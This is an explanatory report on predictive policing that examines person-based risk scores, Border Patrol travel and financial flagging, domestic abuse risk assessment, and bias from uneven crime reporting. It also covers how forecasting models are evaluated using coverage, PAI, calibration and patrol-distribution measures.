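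The published accuracy figures imply that the model flagged about 4% of men, including roughly a fifth of those who later offended. If police watched every man on such a list, they would watch five or six men for each one who went on to commit serious violence, and they would miss most of the men who did.

Adding data from two local police forces, including incidents that never led to charges, did not improve the predictions. This is weak evidence because the data covered only about 8% of the people in the study, but it gives police little reason to score people on unproven allegations. The model wrongly flagged people at similar rates across five ethnic groups, but only after the researchers adjusted for differences in offending rates and in factors such as age. Without that adjustment, a group with a higher recorded offending rate could have more of its members wrongly flagged.

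The model is not in use. But Setchi and colleagues recommend adding violence in prison to the risk scores that probation staff already use, and they encourage police forces to develop their own scores for people with convictions.

The US Border Patrol programme also covers people with no criminal record. Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that cameras read licence plates across the country and an algorithm flags cars by their origin, destination and route. Agents then tip off local police, who find a minor traffic offence to justify a stop. After Alek Schott, from Houston, made an overnight business trip to southern Texas, deputies kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

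The deputy said afterwards, "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens." One former agent claimed an 85% success rate at finding contraband, while another former official knew of no successes based on travel patterns alone. These accounts are recollections, and the total number of stops is unknown, so nobody outside the agency can calculate how often the flags are wrong. A follow-up report, *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025), described objections from several Democratic members of Congress.

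Two of the Border Patrol units that use financial data are in Washington state and Texas, according to *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026). In May 2026 a Montana officer stopped Kyle Olson and told him that his licence plate was obstructed. A government document later showed that an agent had passed on a tip about Olson's financial activity and criminal history. Olson had cannabis products in the car, and he faces charges of drug offences and driving under the influence. This single case does not show how many other drivers police stopped without finding anything.

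The agency declined to say which financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* (October 2026) reports that the agency has also refused to say how it acquired the records. Drivers cannot challenge a mistake in a forecast if they do not know that it led to their stop.

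### Domestic abuse, where police often miss the danger

The case for scoring people is strongest in domestic abuse, which street patrols do little to prevent. Police also have to make predictions about particular people in these cases, with or without software. In England and Wales, officers at the scene go through a questionnaire called DASH, then classify the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. Victims in high-risk cases receive protective services.

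*Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) found that officers were poor at predicting further violence, and sometimes did worse than chance. In Greater Manchester, *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) found that officers scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They gave too much weight to injuries and threats to kill, and overlooked alcohol and drug problems, which were present in nearly 40% of incidents and did predict further violence.

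CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, reported in 2025 that officers had not rated 1,702 of 1,917 cases with a repeat attack (89%) as high-risk. An algorithm using criminal histories could catch up to 1,234 of those, which would still leave 468 missed, or 24% of all 1,917 cases.

Part of this improvement comes from flagging many more people. The best algorithm scored only 0.64 on the same scale. By a rough calculation from these figures, to catch 76% of repeat attacks it would also have to flag about 7,000 of the 14,286 cases that had no repeat attack. Officers wrongly flagged about 1,200. The algorithm would give six times as many warnings as the officers, and about 17% of them would be correct, compared with 16% of the officers' warnings.

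That may be a good trade if a false alarm means an unneeded offer of support and a miss means another attack. In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built this judgement into the algorithm by weighting a miss 5, 10 or 15 times as heavily as a false alarm. A force that can protect only 1,400 victims would gain much less. The researchers therefore suggest using the algorithm to prioritise incoming calls, then a better questionnaire to remove false alarms. The second step could also use skilled officers, who improve their predictions with information not in the questionnaire.

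Killings are even harder to predict. Australian researchers conclude in Police Professional's *Can we predict domestic homicide?* that it is almost impossible to use risk assessments to predict accurately who will try to kill their partner.

### When a correct prediction looks wrong

To judge the officers fairly, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier first had to deal with a "censoring problem", which arises because help triggered by a prediction can prevent the predicted attack. Suppose 20 of 100 abusers will attack again and an officer correctly identifies all 20. If police then protect the victims and prevent 15 of the attacks, the records show five correct predictions and 15 false alarms, so the officer appears to have been wrong about three-quarters of the abusers flagged.

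Existing solutions rely on assigning cases to decision-makers at random, which police forces do not do. Grogger and colleagues instead used a machine-learning method called causal forests to estimate how much the help reduced repeat violence in different kinds of cases. They then used those estimates to infer which attacks would have happened without it. With this adjustment, the officers' results improved, but their skill still appeared low.

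The correction assumes that helped and unhelped victims with similar records faced similar danger. If officers helped some victims because of a danger missing from the records, the method will underestimate how many attacks the officers prevented.

A better algorithm would also need a better response, because identifying more victims will not protect them if the help they then receive does not work. In *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023) found that the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect on repeat violence, whereas pressing charges reduced it substantially. CEP puts that reduction at 40% of the average rate.

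### Is "places, not people" a good rule?

None of these programmes compared forecasting places with forecasting people while keeping the police response the same. Pittsburgh's officers were supposed to talk with residents, while Pasco's deputies harassed families. Much of the difference in harm may therefore come from what police did rather than what the software predicted.

The rule to forecast places rather than people is still a sensible default for deciding whom to stop, watch or visit. Chicago's list was associated with more arrests but no fewer shootings, and in Pasco County the visits themselves were abusive. A bad patrol plan can harm people too, but police can change it without removing a label from anyone. The European Union has banned some forecasts about individuals.

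The rule is too broad when the aim is to protect victims. A force that refused to use scores in domestic abuse cases would still be relying on officers who miss almost nine in ten repeat attacks. A reasonable exception would cover cases where someone has already called the police and a high score leads to an offer of help. Officers should not be allowed to use the score to justify an unrelated stop, and the force should test whether the help reduces violence.

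Better models alone would not meet that last condition. In *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) used 346,685 British conviction records to build reoffending forecasts. The forecasts met five definitions of fairness, with differences between demographic groups of less than one percentage point. The researchers have proposed a randomised trial to test whether police could use the forecasts to reduce crime while targeting fewer people.

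## Choosing the crimes and records the model learns from

A police force that forecasts where crime will happen has to choose which crimes to forecast (the model's target) and which records the model learns from (its inputs). These choices largely determine which districts get too many patrols and which get too few. Each choice needs its own check, because a force can exclude drug offences from the target and still include drug arrests in the inputs.

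### Three tests for a target

A crime is a good target for prediction if it is serious, if patrols can deter it, and if it reaches police records whether or not an officer is nearby. Patrols take up officers' time and can burden residents, which is hard to justify for littering. A marked police car may deter a street robber but does nothing about fraud. Owners usually report stolen cars even where police rarely patrol, but cannabis possession is usually recorded only when an officer finds it.

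These tests give very different results for common target crimes. The reporting rates below are US survey figures for 2018, cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The estimates of how well patrols deter each crime are rough judgements.

| Crime | Can a visible patrol deter it? | Who usually brings it to police attention | Reporting rate |
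|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Often, on the street | Victim or witness | 63% |
| Aggravated assault | In public places, rarely at home | Victim or witness | 61% |
| Simple assault | In public places, rarely at home | Victim or witness | 38% |
| Rape and sexual assault | Rarely | Victim | 25% |
| Drug possession | It may only move it | An officer who searches someone | Unknown |

The Pittsburgh researchers explain in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* that they chose serious violent crime because reports of it depend less on police presence than reports of other crimes do. Their target included rape, which does badly on two of the three tests. Choosing only serious crimes, which are rare, also left the model with few to learn from. A force that wants more data can add burglary or car theft, but each addition moves patrols towards places that may not have the most serious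 violence.

### Drug records in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, is the best-known demonstration of the problems with training a model on crimes that officers discover. To estimate how many people used illegal drugs in each grid square of Oakland, California, without relying on police data, they combined a 2011 national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's census.

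Estimated drug use was spread across the city roughly in line with population, but drug arrests in the 2010 police records were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, whose residents are mostly non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. When the researchers assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime in flagged squares, the algorithm's crime predictions for those squares rose steadily, creating a feedback loop.

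PredPol objected to Lum and Isaac's study on the grounds that it did not forecast drug crime. The Markup (2021), a news site, also points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and Oakland's police had turned the technology down, according to the headline of Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a non-profit that analyses human rights data, Lum replied that she and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys provide a comparison independent of the police. That is a fair reason, but the study therefore provides no direct evidence about forecasts of burglary.

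Another objection is that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. This reply is only partly convincing, because officers on patrol mostly see what happens outdoors, and street dealing may well cluster in a few places. But outdoor drug crime would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold gap. The simulation is good evidence for keeping drug offences out of both the model's target and its inputs.

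### Records from unlawful policing

Police behaviour still affects the records that remain after drug offences are left out. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) use "dirty data" to mean records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. These include arrests based on planted evidence and crime counts that commanders have manipulated.

The researchers looked at 13 US jurisdictions that had used forecasting software and where police misconduct had been investigated or found. They compared the dates of the misconduct with public information about the software. In nine of the 13, the software appears to have used records from a period of unlawful or biased policing. This is uncertain because police and vendors publish little about their training data. The comparison also can't show how much the bad records changed the forecasts.

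More than a hundred retired senior New York police officers told researchers that pressure to reduce crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes and persuaded victims not to file complaints. Some officers in the city also planted drugs or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. The records of a neighbourhood policed this way omit some robberies and include false drug arrests. Training a model on its recorded serious crimes would therefore give the neighbourhood too little protection, while training on its arrests would bring too much enforcement.

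PredPol excluded drug offences and traffic citations to avoid officer bias, but Richardson and colleagues point out that officers also decide whether to record an incident as a crime. A force should therefore find out whether a court or an investigator has criticised its records for the years it plans to use. It may be able to leave those years out, since PredPol recommended only two to five years of data. It is harder to choose a date after which the records are reliable, because court settlements require police to change their conduct but rarely deal with the records already made.

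### Two districts with 100 burglaries each

Suppose a force has honest records and uses only burglaries that victims reported. Two districts, Hillside and Riverside, each had 100 burglaries last year. Hillside's residents reported 60% of theirs and Riverside's reported 20%. The force divides its patrols between the districts in proportion to recorded burglaries.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
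| Burglaries that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Reporting rate | 60% | 20% |
| Burglaries on record | 60 | 20 |
| Share of patrols | 75% | 25% |
| Police-to-crime ratio, using records | 1 | 1 |
| Police-to-crime ratio, using all burglaries | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Hillside gets three times Riverside's patrols for the same number of burglaries. An auditor who has only the police records will pass the system, because comparing the patrols with the same incomplete figures the force used to assign them makes both ratios come out at exactly 1.

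The size of the error follows from a short formula. If district i has cᵢ crimes and a reporting rate of rᵢ, its share of patrols is rᵢcᵢ / Σrⱼcⱼ and its share of crime is cᵢ / Σcⱼ. Dividing one by the other gives

true police-to-crime ratio = rᵢ / r̄

where r̄ is the reporting rate for all the districts' crimes taken together. Here r̄ is 40%, so the ratios are 60/40 = 1.5 and 20/40 = 0.5.

Under the formula, a low reporting rate does not by itself skew the patrols. If residents of both districts reported 20% of burglaries, each district would have 20 on record and get half the patrols. For a force choosing a target, similar reporting rates across the city therefore matter more than high ones, although having fewer records makes forecasts noisier. A simulation that gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate cannot show the skew that unequal reporting causes. *A Comparative Simulation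 Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, makes this assumption and lists it among its limitations.

### What uneven reporting did to forecasts for Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues used real reporting rates to examine the problem. Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

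The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched each district's victim numbers, then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its real reporting rate. They trained one self-exciting model, similar to PredPol's, on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre-square cells with the most predicted crime. They repeated the simulation, training and prediction 50 times.

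The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén, which had the city's highest victimisation rate and its lowest reporting rate, only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where residents reported 28% of crimes, got 126.1%, or about three extra cells a day. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to pick it.

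Usaquén did much worse than the formula for Hillside and Riverside predicts. With patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it would have received nearly 60% of the patrols its crime warranted. The cut-off probably explains the difference, because a cell that drops from 45th to 55th place loses its whole patrol. A moderate undercount can therefore remove most of a district's hot spots.

The researchers trained the same kind of model that they had used to simulate the crimes, so little else could have caused the errors. A simple moving average, like the one Pittsburgh used for chronic hot spots, produced similar errors. But the simulation did not include patrols, which might deter crime or change how willing people are to report it. Either effect could widen or narrow the gaps.

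A police force can't tell from income or race alone which of its districts under-report crime. Usaquén, which got too few hot spots, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while the districts that got too many were middle-class or working-class. In the United States, one study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations.

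### Correcting the records with a victim survey

One remedy is to divide each district's recorded crime by its reporting rate. Hillside's 60 recorded burglaries become 60 / 0.6 = 100 and Riverside's 20 become 20 / 0.2 = 100, so each district gets half the patrols.

In the Bogotá simulation, this correction brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but it often picked the wrong cells. Suppose two blocks in Riverside each had five burglaries, and victims happened to report two on one block and none on the other. Dividing by the reporting rate of 0.2 gives ten burglaries on the first block and still none on the second. The total is right, but patrols go to only one of two equally burgled blocks. To fix this, a force would need to survey hundreds of tiny areas separately to get a reporting rate for every cell.

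The simulation also used the exact reporting rate for each district, which no real police force knows. If the chamber of commerce had divided its 10,000 interviews evenly among the districts, it would have spoken to about 530 people in Usaquén. About 95 of them would have been victims, and only 12 would have reported the crime. With so few people, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%, so 100 recorded crimes could mean that anywhere from 500 to nearly 1,700 took place.

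Surveys can also suggest opposite corrections. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which better-off residents of Bogotá were twice as likely as poorer ones to report a crime. A force that based its correction on this pattern would move patrols away from wealthy Usaquén, while the chamber's district figures would lead it to send more there. Part of the problem is that surveys usually record where victims live, and people often become victims somewhere else. The US national survey covers about 95,000 households, but its reporting rates are published only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas.

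Reporting rates also change. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods in particular became much less likely to report crimes after news broke that police had beaten an unarmed Black man. Better policing can lead people to report more. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) describes a model of Bolivia in which reporting depends on trust in institutions, so a rise in police records after a reform does not necessarily mean that crime rose.

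Suppose officers in Riverside earn residents' trust and the reporting rate doubles from 20% to 40%. Recorded burglaries rise from 20 to 40, although no more homes have been burgled. If the force still divides by the old rate, it will estimate 200 burglaries instead of 100 and over-police Riverside by sending it two thirds of the patrols.

A rough reporting rate can still be useful in an audit. Suppose the auditor knows only that Riverside's rate is between 15% and 30%, while Hillside's is close to 60%. Under the original patrol plan, Riverside's true police-to-crime ratio is between 0.44 and 0.63. Riverside is under-policed at every rate in the range, although the auditor can't say exactly how many patrols it should have. Auditors should publish the range of possible true ratios next to the ratio based on records.

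### Models that estimate the reporting rate

Where no local survey exists, researchers can try to estimate with a model how much crime is missing from the records. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, built a neural network with two branches. One branch uses past crime records and mobile-phone data on people's movements to estimate the true number of crimes in a census tract the next day. The other uses census data to estimate the tract's reporting rate. For property crime, the data are poverty and unemployment. For violent crime, they are seven measures, including poverty, the share of residents who cannot speak English and the share born abroad.

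During training, the network multiplies the two estimates and compares the result with the number of recorded crimes. To forecast, it uses only the estimate of true crime and flags tracts where that estimate is above the city average.

The researchers tested the network with and without the reporting branch on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis. They used several measures of fairness between white residents and three minority groups. The reporting branch reduced unfairness by more than 5% in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and in 85% of those for violent crime.

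It also made the forecasts less accurate in most cases. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when a model finds most of the hot spots and raises few false alarms.

| City | Property crime, without and with the branch | Violent crime, without and with the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.576, 0.559 | 0.201, 0.151 |
| Baltimore | 0.405, 0.386 | 0.410, 0.366 |
| Chicago | 0.362, 0.362 | 0.286, 0.215 |
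| Minneapolis | 0.543, 0.444 | 0.331, 0.287 |

Some of this loss may not be real, because only recorded crimes were available for the test. If the network correctly flagged a tract where nobody had reported the crimes, that counted as a mistake. For the same reason, the test can't show that the corrected forecasts were closer to actual crime.

Estimating the amount of crime and the reporting rate at once has a deeper problem. Twenty recorded burglaries could mean 100 burglaries with a 20% reporting rate or 40 with a 50% rate, and both fit the records perfectly. The network has to rely on census data to choose between them. But poverty may affect the amount of crime as well as the reporting rate, and nothing in the records separates the two effects.

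The results give some reason to worry about this. Wu and Frias-Martinez report that the network improved fairness partly by placing fewer minority residents in predicted hot spots. Yet they introduce the method with evidence that low-income households under-report crime. If that were the main problem in these cities, a correction should often add hot spots in poor minority areas. The network may instead have treated high recorded crime there as a sign of high reporting. If that was a mistake, the network reduced apparent over-policing by taking protection away from victims.

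*Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (Das, Banerjee and Sun, 2025) avoids part of this problem by using reporting rates from a survey. The method simulates crimes, deletes some to imitate non-reporting, and adjusts the simulation until a neural network cannot reliably distinguish the remaining records from the observed ones. On simulated data based on Bogotá, it recovered the true pattern of crime better than ordinary fitting did.

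Their work also shows that missing reports can hide temporary hot spots. In the simulated city, each crime set off about 0.94 further crimes on average, and the extra risk halved every three and a half days. An ordinary model trained on the reported crimes estimated about 0.27 further crimes and a halving time of nearly 18 days. When nobody reports the first of two linked burglaries, the second looks like an isolated event. The simulation also deleted some crimes to match the city's victim numbers, so not all of the error comes from non-reporting. Still, a force with many unreported crimes could react too weakly to a new cluster and then keep its patrols there too long.

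A more modest approach looks for suspicious records without trying to correct them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area with similar areas and flags those whose records differ. According to the paper, this does not estimate missing crime. The method could help a police force decide where to run a local survey, although it would miss an area that under-reports if similar areas all under-report in the same way.

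### Calls, hospital records and the built environment

Emergency call logs can fill one of two gaps in police records. CREST's *Bad data worse predictions* explains that victims do not report every crime, and police do not record every crime reported to them. A call log captures an incident before an officer decides whether to write it up, which matters where police treat residents differently. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite a 1981 book which found that police in Kensington tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report at all. Call logs would include the rejected reports but not the crimes that nobody phoned in. They also contain false alarms, malicious calls and repeated calls about the same incident.

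Hospital records can show some of the violence that victims never report to the police. If emergency departments ask injured patients where the assault happened and pass on the location without names, a police force can compare those locations with its own map. This works only for violence that causes injuries, so it would not help Riverside's burglary victims. Patients may not remember the exact place or may refuse to give it, and some may avoid treatment if they think the hospital is helping the police. Hospital data are therefore better suited to checking a violence forecast than to choosing individual street corners.

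Environmental features, such as bars and vacant buildings, can help predict crime where residents rarely call the police. But the software still uses recorded crime to learn how much each feature matters. If people who live near vacant buildings seldom report burglaries, the software will underestimate the risk of burglary there.

Features can also keep patrols in the same kind of area for years. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026), a review of 62 British papers, links deprivation to higher rates of burglary, robbery and theft, without establishing that it causes them. Deprivation changes slowly, so if a force used it as an input and then cut burglary in a poor district by fitting better locks, the forecast could keep sending patrols there.

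Some inputs bring police activity back into the model. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, experimented with a model whose inputs included recent juvenile arrests and whether people on probation or parole lived in a cell. A force could therefore choose a sound target such as burglary and still send more patrols to places where officers had arrested more teenagers. Reviewers therefore need the full list of inputs as well as the target.

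### A separate model for each crime

Many forces add different crimes together, which hides differences in seriousness and reporting. Station commanders in Colombia, for instance, receive briefings that give a single total for all types of reported crime. Suppose a shopping street has 100 thefts, of which shops report 40, and a nearby road has 20 robberies, of which victims report 12. A model that combines these reports ranks the shopping street far above the road, although the robberies may be a much better reason for a patrol.

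A police force that models each type of crime separately can correct for that crime's reporting rate and choose a suitable response to it. Moews (2025), in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis*, found that hot spots in Chicago differed in their mix of crimes and that the mix changed over two decades. A single ranking for all crimes would hide these differences.

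The disadvantage of separate models is that each has less data. Pittsburgh already had few serious violent crimes to learn from, and dividing them among four models would leave each with almost none in any one place. Separate models are more practical for common crimes such as burglary and car theft. The force must also decide how many patrols to give each list of hot spots. It makes this decision with a combined model too, but implicitly, through how it adds up the crimes.

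### When officers ignore the reporting rate

An experiment with 182 police captains in Colombia suggests that leaving the records unchanged, showing commanders the reporting rates and trusting them to adjust would often fail. González and colleagues showed the captains the number of crime reports and the reporting rate for each of two fictional neighbourhoods, and paid them for correctly choosing the one with more crime. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), an earlier draft of the study, gives an example in which one neighbourhood has 120 reports and a 75% reporting rate, and the other has 100 reports and a 50% rate. The true totals are 160 and 200, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime.

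When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, the captains chose correctly 77% of the time. When they had to take the reporting rate into account, they chose correctly only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. 36% did not look at the rates when given the option.

Advice from an algorithm that made the correction did not improve the captains' choices on average. Captains who ignored reporting rates tended to override the advice when it contradicted the raw numbers, so it mostly failed to change the choices of those who needed it. Real commanders may choose better in districts they know than in the experiment's invented neighbourhoods, but they never have the exact reporting rates that the experiment provided.

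Software should therefore apply any correction before it ranks the boxes, and it should tell officers why a place with few recorded crimes is on the list. The force should log each time a commander moves patrols from such a place to one with more reports. Without that log, the force could correct Riverside's forecast and not notice that patrols were still going to Hillside.

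## Testing a model against several criteria

After a police force has chosen a target crime and a set of records, it still has to choose a model. It can compare candidates on old data before any officer acts on a forecast, which takes few resources and harms nobody. The comparison needs more than one score, because the model whose forecasts capture the most crime may direct every patrol to the same few blocks, and the one that spreads patrols most widely may miss nearly all the crime.

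### How to run the test

Suppose a police force has five years of records. An analyst tunes the candidate models on the first two years, then works through the other three a week at a time. For each week, every model ranks the city's grid cells using only what the police knew before that week began. The analyst counts the crimes that fell in each model's top-ranked cells, then adds the week to the training data.

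The records have to stay in time order. If the analyst held back a random fifth of them for testing, a model could learn from Thursday's burglary on a street and then be tested on forecasting Tuesday's. Similarly, a burglary belongs in the training data from the day it was reported, not the day it happened, because a family on a fortnight's holiday may not find the broken window until they come home.

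Every comparison needs a simple baseline, such as a count of each cell's crimes over the past year. If a complicated model can't beat that count, the force would be paying for software that is harder to explain and forecasts no better.

The force should also set its limits before anyone sees the results. For example, it might reject any model that catches over one percentage point less crime than the baseline, or that gives any district a police-to-crime ratio below 0.7. Testing ten models on six measures produces 60 scores, and someone who already favours a product can usually find a measure on which it wins. The best model's score is also probably due partly to luck, so it is worth keeping the last few months of data out of the comparison and using them once, to check the winner.

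Crime patterns shift and patrols change them, so the force has to repeat the test on a schedule. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick and colleagues recommend that data analysts do this with officers who know the area. The results of successive tests are also worth comparing, because a gap between districts that is still within the limit but wider at every test is an early warning. *FairSense* (2025), which describes a way to test machine-learning systems over long periods, includes a simulated police force that concentrates on the 50 top-ranked cells. The researchers measure how much the differences in over-policing between districts grow, both on average and at their worst, and a real force could do the same.

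### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of crimes that fall inside the selected cells:

coverage = n / N

Here n is the number of crimes in the selected cells and N is the number in the whole city. Selecting more of the city can always raise a model's coverage, so models have to be compared using the same amount of area, set by how much the force can patrol. Fitzpatrick and colleagues put this at 1% to 3% of a city for most hot spot programmes.

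The prediction accuracy index, or PAI, divides coverage by the share of the city's area that the model selected:

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

where a is the selected area and A is the area of the city. Cells chosen at random score about 1. A model that catches 12% of crime in 1% of the city scores 12. But one that catches 2% of crime in 0.1% of the city scores 20, although it misses nearly everything. The index is therefore easy to raise by selecting a tiny area around the very worst corners.

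A related measure, PEI*, compares the forecast with the best that anyone could have done:

PEI* = n / n*

where n* is the largest number of crimes that any selection of the same size would have caught, worked out afterwards. If a model caught 12 crimes and a perfect selection would have caught 40, it scores 0.3.

A 2017 forecasting competition run by the National Institute of Justice gives an idea of how much the choice of measure matters. According to Amstat News (2018), police in Portland, Oregon, supplied five years of calls for service, and entrants forecast burglary, car theft, street crime and all calls together over periods from one week to three months. The institute named separate winners for two measures, PAI and PEI*. In the two business divisions, the same entrant won outright on both measures in only three of 40 contests.

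If all the entrants had selected the same area on the same grid, the two measures would have ranked them identically, since each would depend only on n. The different winners therefore reflect choices about the size and layout of the cells as well as skill at forecasting. *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* describes how Mohler and Porter chose the size and angle of their grid, and trained their model, to maximize PAI. Their team won nine of the 20 PAI contests for large businesses and none of the 20 for PEI*.

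*Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is* (White and Hunt, 2022) found that police and vendors still mostly used the Predictive Accuracy Index (PAI), despite its known problems and advice to use several indices. It also found no agreement on what makes a map good. *A Discussion of Current Crime Forecasting Indices* (White, Hunt and Green, 2023) likewise argues for combining the indices with other measures.

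Neither index shows where in the city a model goes wrong. For that, the analyst can check its calibration by area:

calibration of district i = crimes forecast in i / crimes recorded in i

Suppose a model forecasts 60 robberies in Northside and 30 in Southside over the test year, and each district records 40, giving calibration figures of 1.5 and 0.75. Northside's cells will rank too high and receive patrols that should have gone to Southside's, even if citywide coverage looks good. With numbers this small, some of the error is chance. A count of 40 could easily have been anywhere from 28 to 52, so the forecast of 60 is probably a real mistake, but the forecast of 30 may not be.

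### Measures of how patrols are shared

No patrols follow from a forecast on old data, so the analyst has to assume some, usually the same amount in every selected cell. She can then work out each neighbourhood's police-to-crime ratio and compare groups of residents. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* uses this gap:

gap = | average ratio in Black neighbourhoods − average ratio in white neighbourhoods |

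The researchers add a small constant to each neighbourhood's patrols and crimes to avoid dividing by zero when a neighbourhood has no crime that day.

Averaging neighbourhoods' ratios of patrol share to crime share gives too much weight to those with very little crime. Suppose a group lives in two neighbourhoods, one with 1% of the city's crime and 4% of its patrols, the other with 19% of the crime and 16% of the patrols. Their ratios are 4 and 0.84, which average 2.42 and suggest severe over-policing. But the two neighbourhoods together have 20% of the crime and 20% of the patrols, a ratio of 1. An auditor should add up the shares before calculating the group's ratio, and report each neighbourhood's figures alongside the total. The auditor should also say which group has the higher ratio, since an absolute gap of 0.5 doesn't show this.

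The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, summarises how unevenly patrols fall across all neighbourhoods without sorting them by race. With n neighbourhoods in order from fewest patrols to most, and Sᵢ as the running total up to neighbourhood i,

Gini = (n + 1 − 2 × ΣSᵢ / Sₙ) / n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same number of patrols and close to 1 when one of many neighbourhoods has them all. An analyst can also apply the formula to each neighbourhood's police-to-crime ratio. A Gini of 0 then means that every neighbourhood has patrols in proportion to its crime.

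These measures can all look good in a given week even if the patrols never move. Fitzpatrick and colleagues therefore devised selection entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its choices over the whole test:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all selections that went to cell i. If a model chooses the same cell every week, p is 1 for that cell and H is 0 bits. If it chooses four cells equally often, each has a p of 0.25, and H is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally used cells that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than bits.

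High entropy doesn't by itself make a model good, because a model that picked cells at random would score highest. Entropy also doesn't measure who lives in the cells, so a model could score high by rotating through hundreds of cells in a single neighbourhood. None of the measures that use crime counts can detect unreported crime, a weakness they share with any audit based on police records.

### Ten models in Pittsburgh

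Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested ten models on 206,150 crime records and about a million 911 calls from June 2011 to June 2016. They used two years of data for tuning and three for weekly forecasts, retraining the models on a moving two-year window. To score accuracy, they plotted coverage against the share of the city selected and took the area under the curve up to 1% of the city. The table shows scores relative to the best model's, which is set at 100.

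| Model | Accuracy | Selection entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month moving average | 100 | 6.38 | 83 |
| Neural network using each cell's history | 94 | 8.42 | 343 |
| Self-exciting model using several types of record | 84 | 7.58 | 191 |
| Density map | 81 | 6.83 | 114 |
| Self-exciting model using violent crime only | 66 | 6.34 | 81 |

The moving average ranked first, with the best coverage at every area size up to about 3% of the city, although all ten models did about equally well on the smallest areas. The self-exciting model that used only violent crime, the closest of the ten to PredPol's published method, ranked last. The published scores have no margins of error, so the moving average's lead over the neural network may be partly due to chance.

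The moving average probably succeeds because Pittsburgh's highest-crime places hardly change. Cells that stayed on its list for the entire three years made up 70% of its selections. Serious violent crime is also rare, at about 50 offences a week across some 7,000 cells, so last week's map is nearly empty and gives a model little information. A full year of counts smooths out much of the weekly noise. A neural network has to estimate many more quantities from the same few crimes.

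The moving average selected nearly the same cells for patrol every week. One per cent of Pittsburgh is about 70 cells, and a model that picked the same 70 every week would have an entropy of 6.1 bits. The moving average had an entropy of 6.38 bits. Even the neural network, which had the highest entropy of the ten models, gave 44% of its selections to cells it selected more than three-quarters of the time.

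The police commanders also wanted to catch short flare-ups, so the researchers retrained the neural network to forecast rises above each cell's normal level of crime. Its entropy rose to 10.53 bits, equivalent to an even spread over almost 1,500 cells, but it correctly predicted less crime. No single model did well on both accuracy and dispersion, so the researchers used the moving average for half of the hot spots and the retrained network for the other half.

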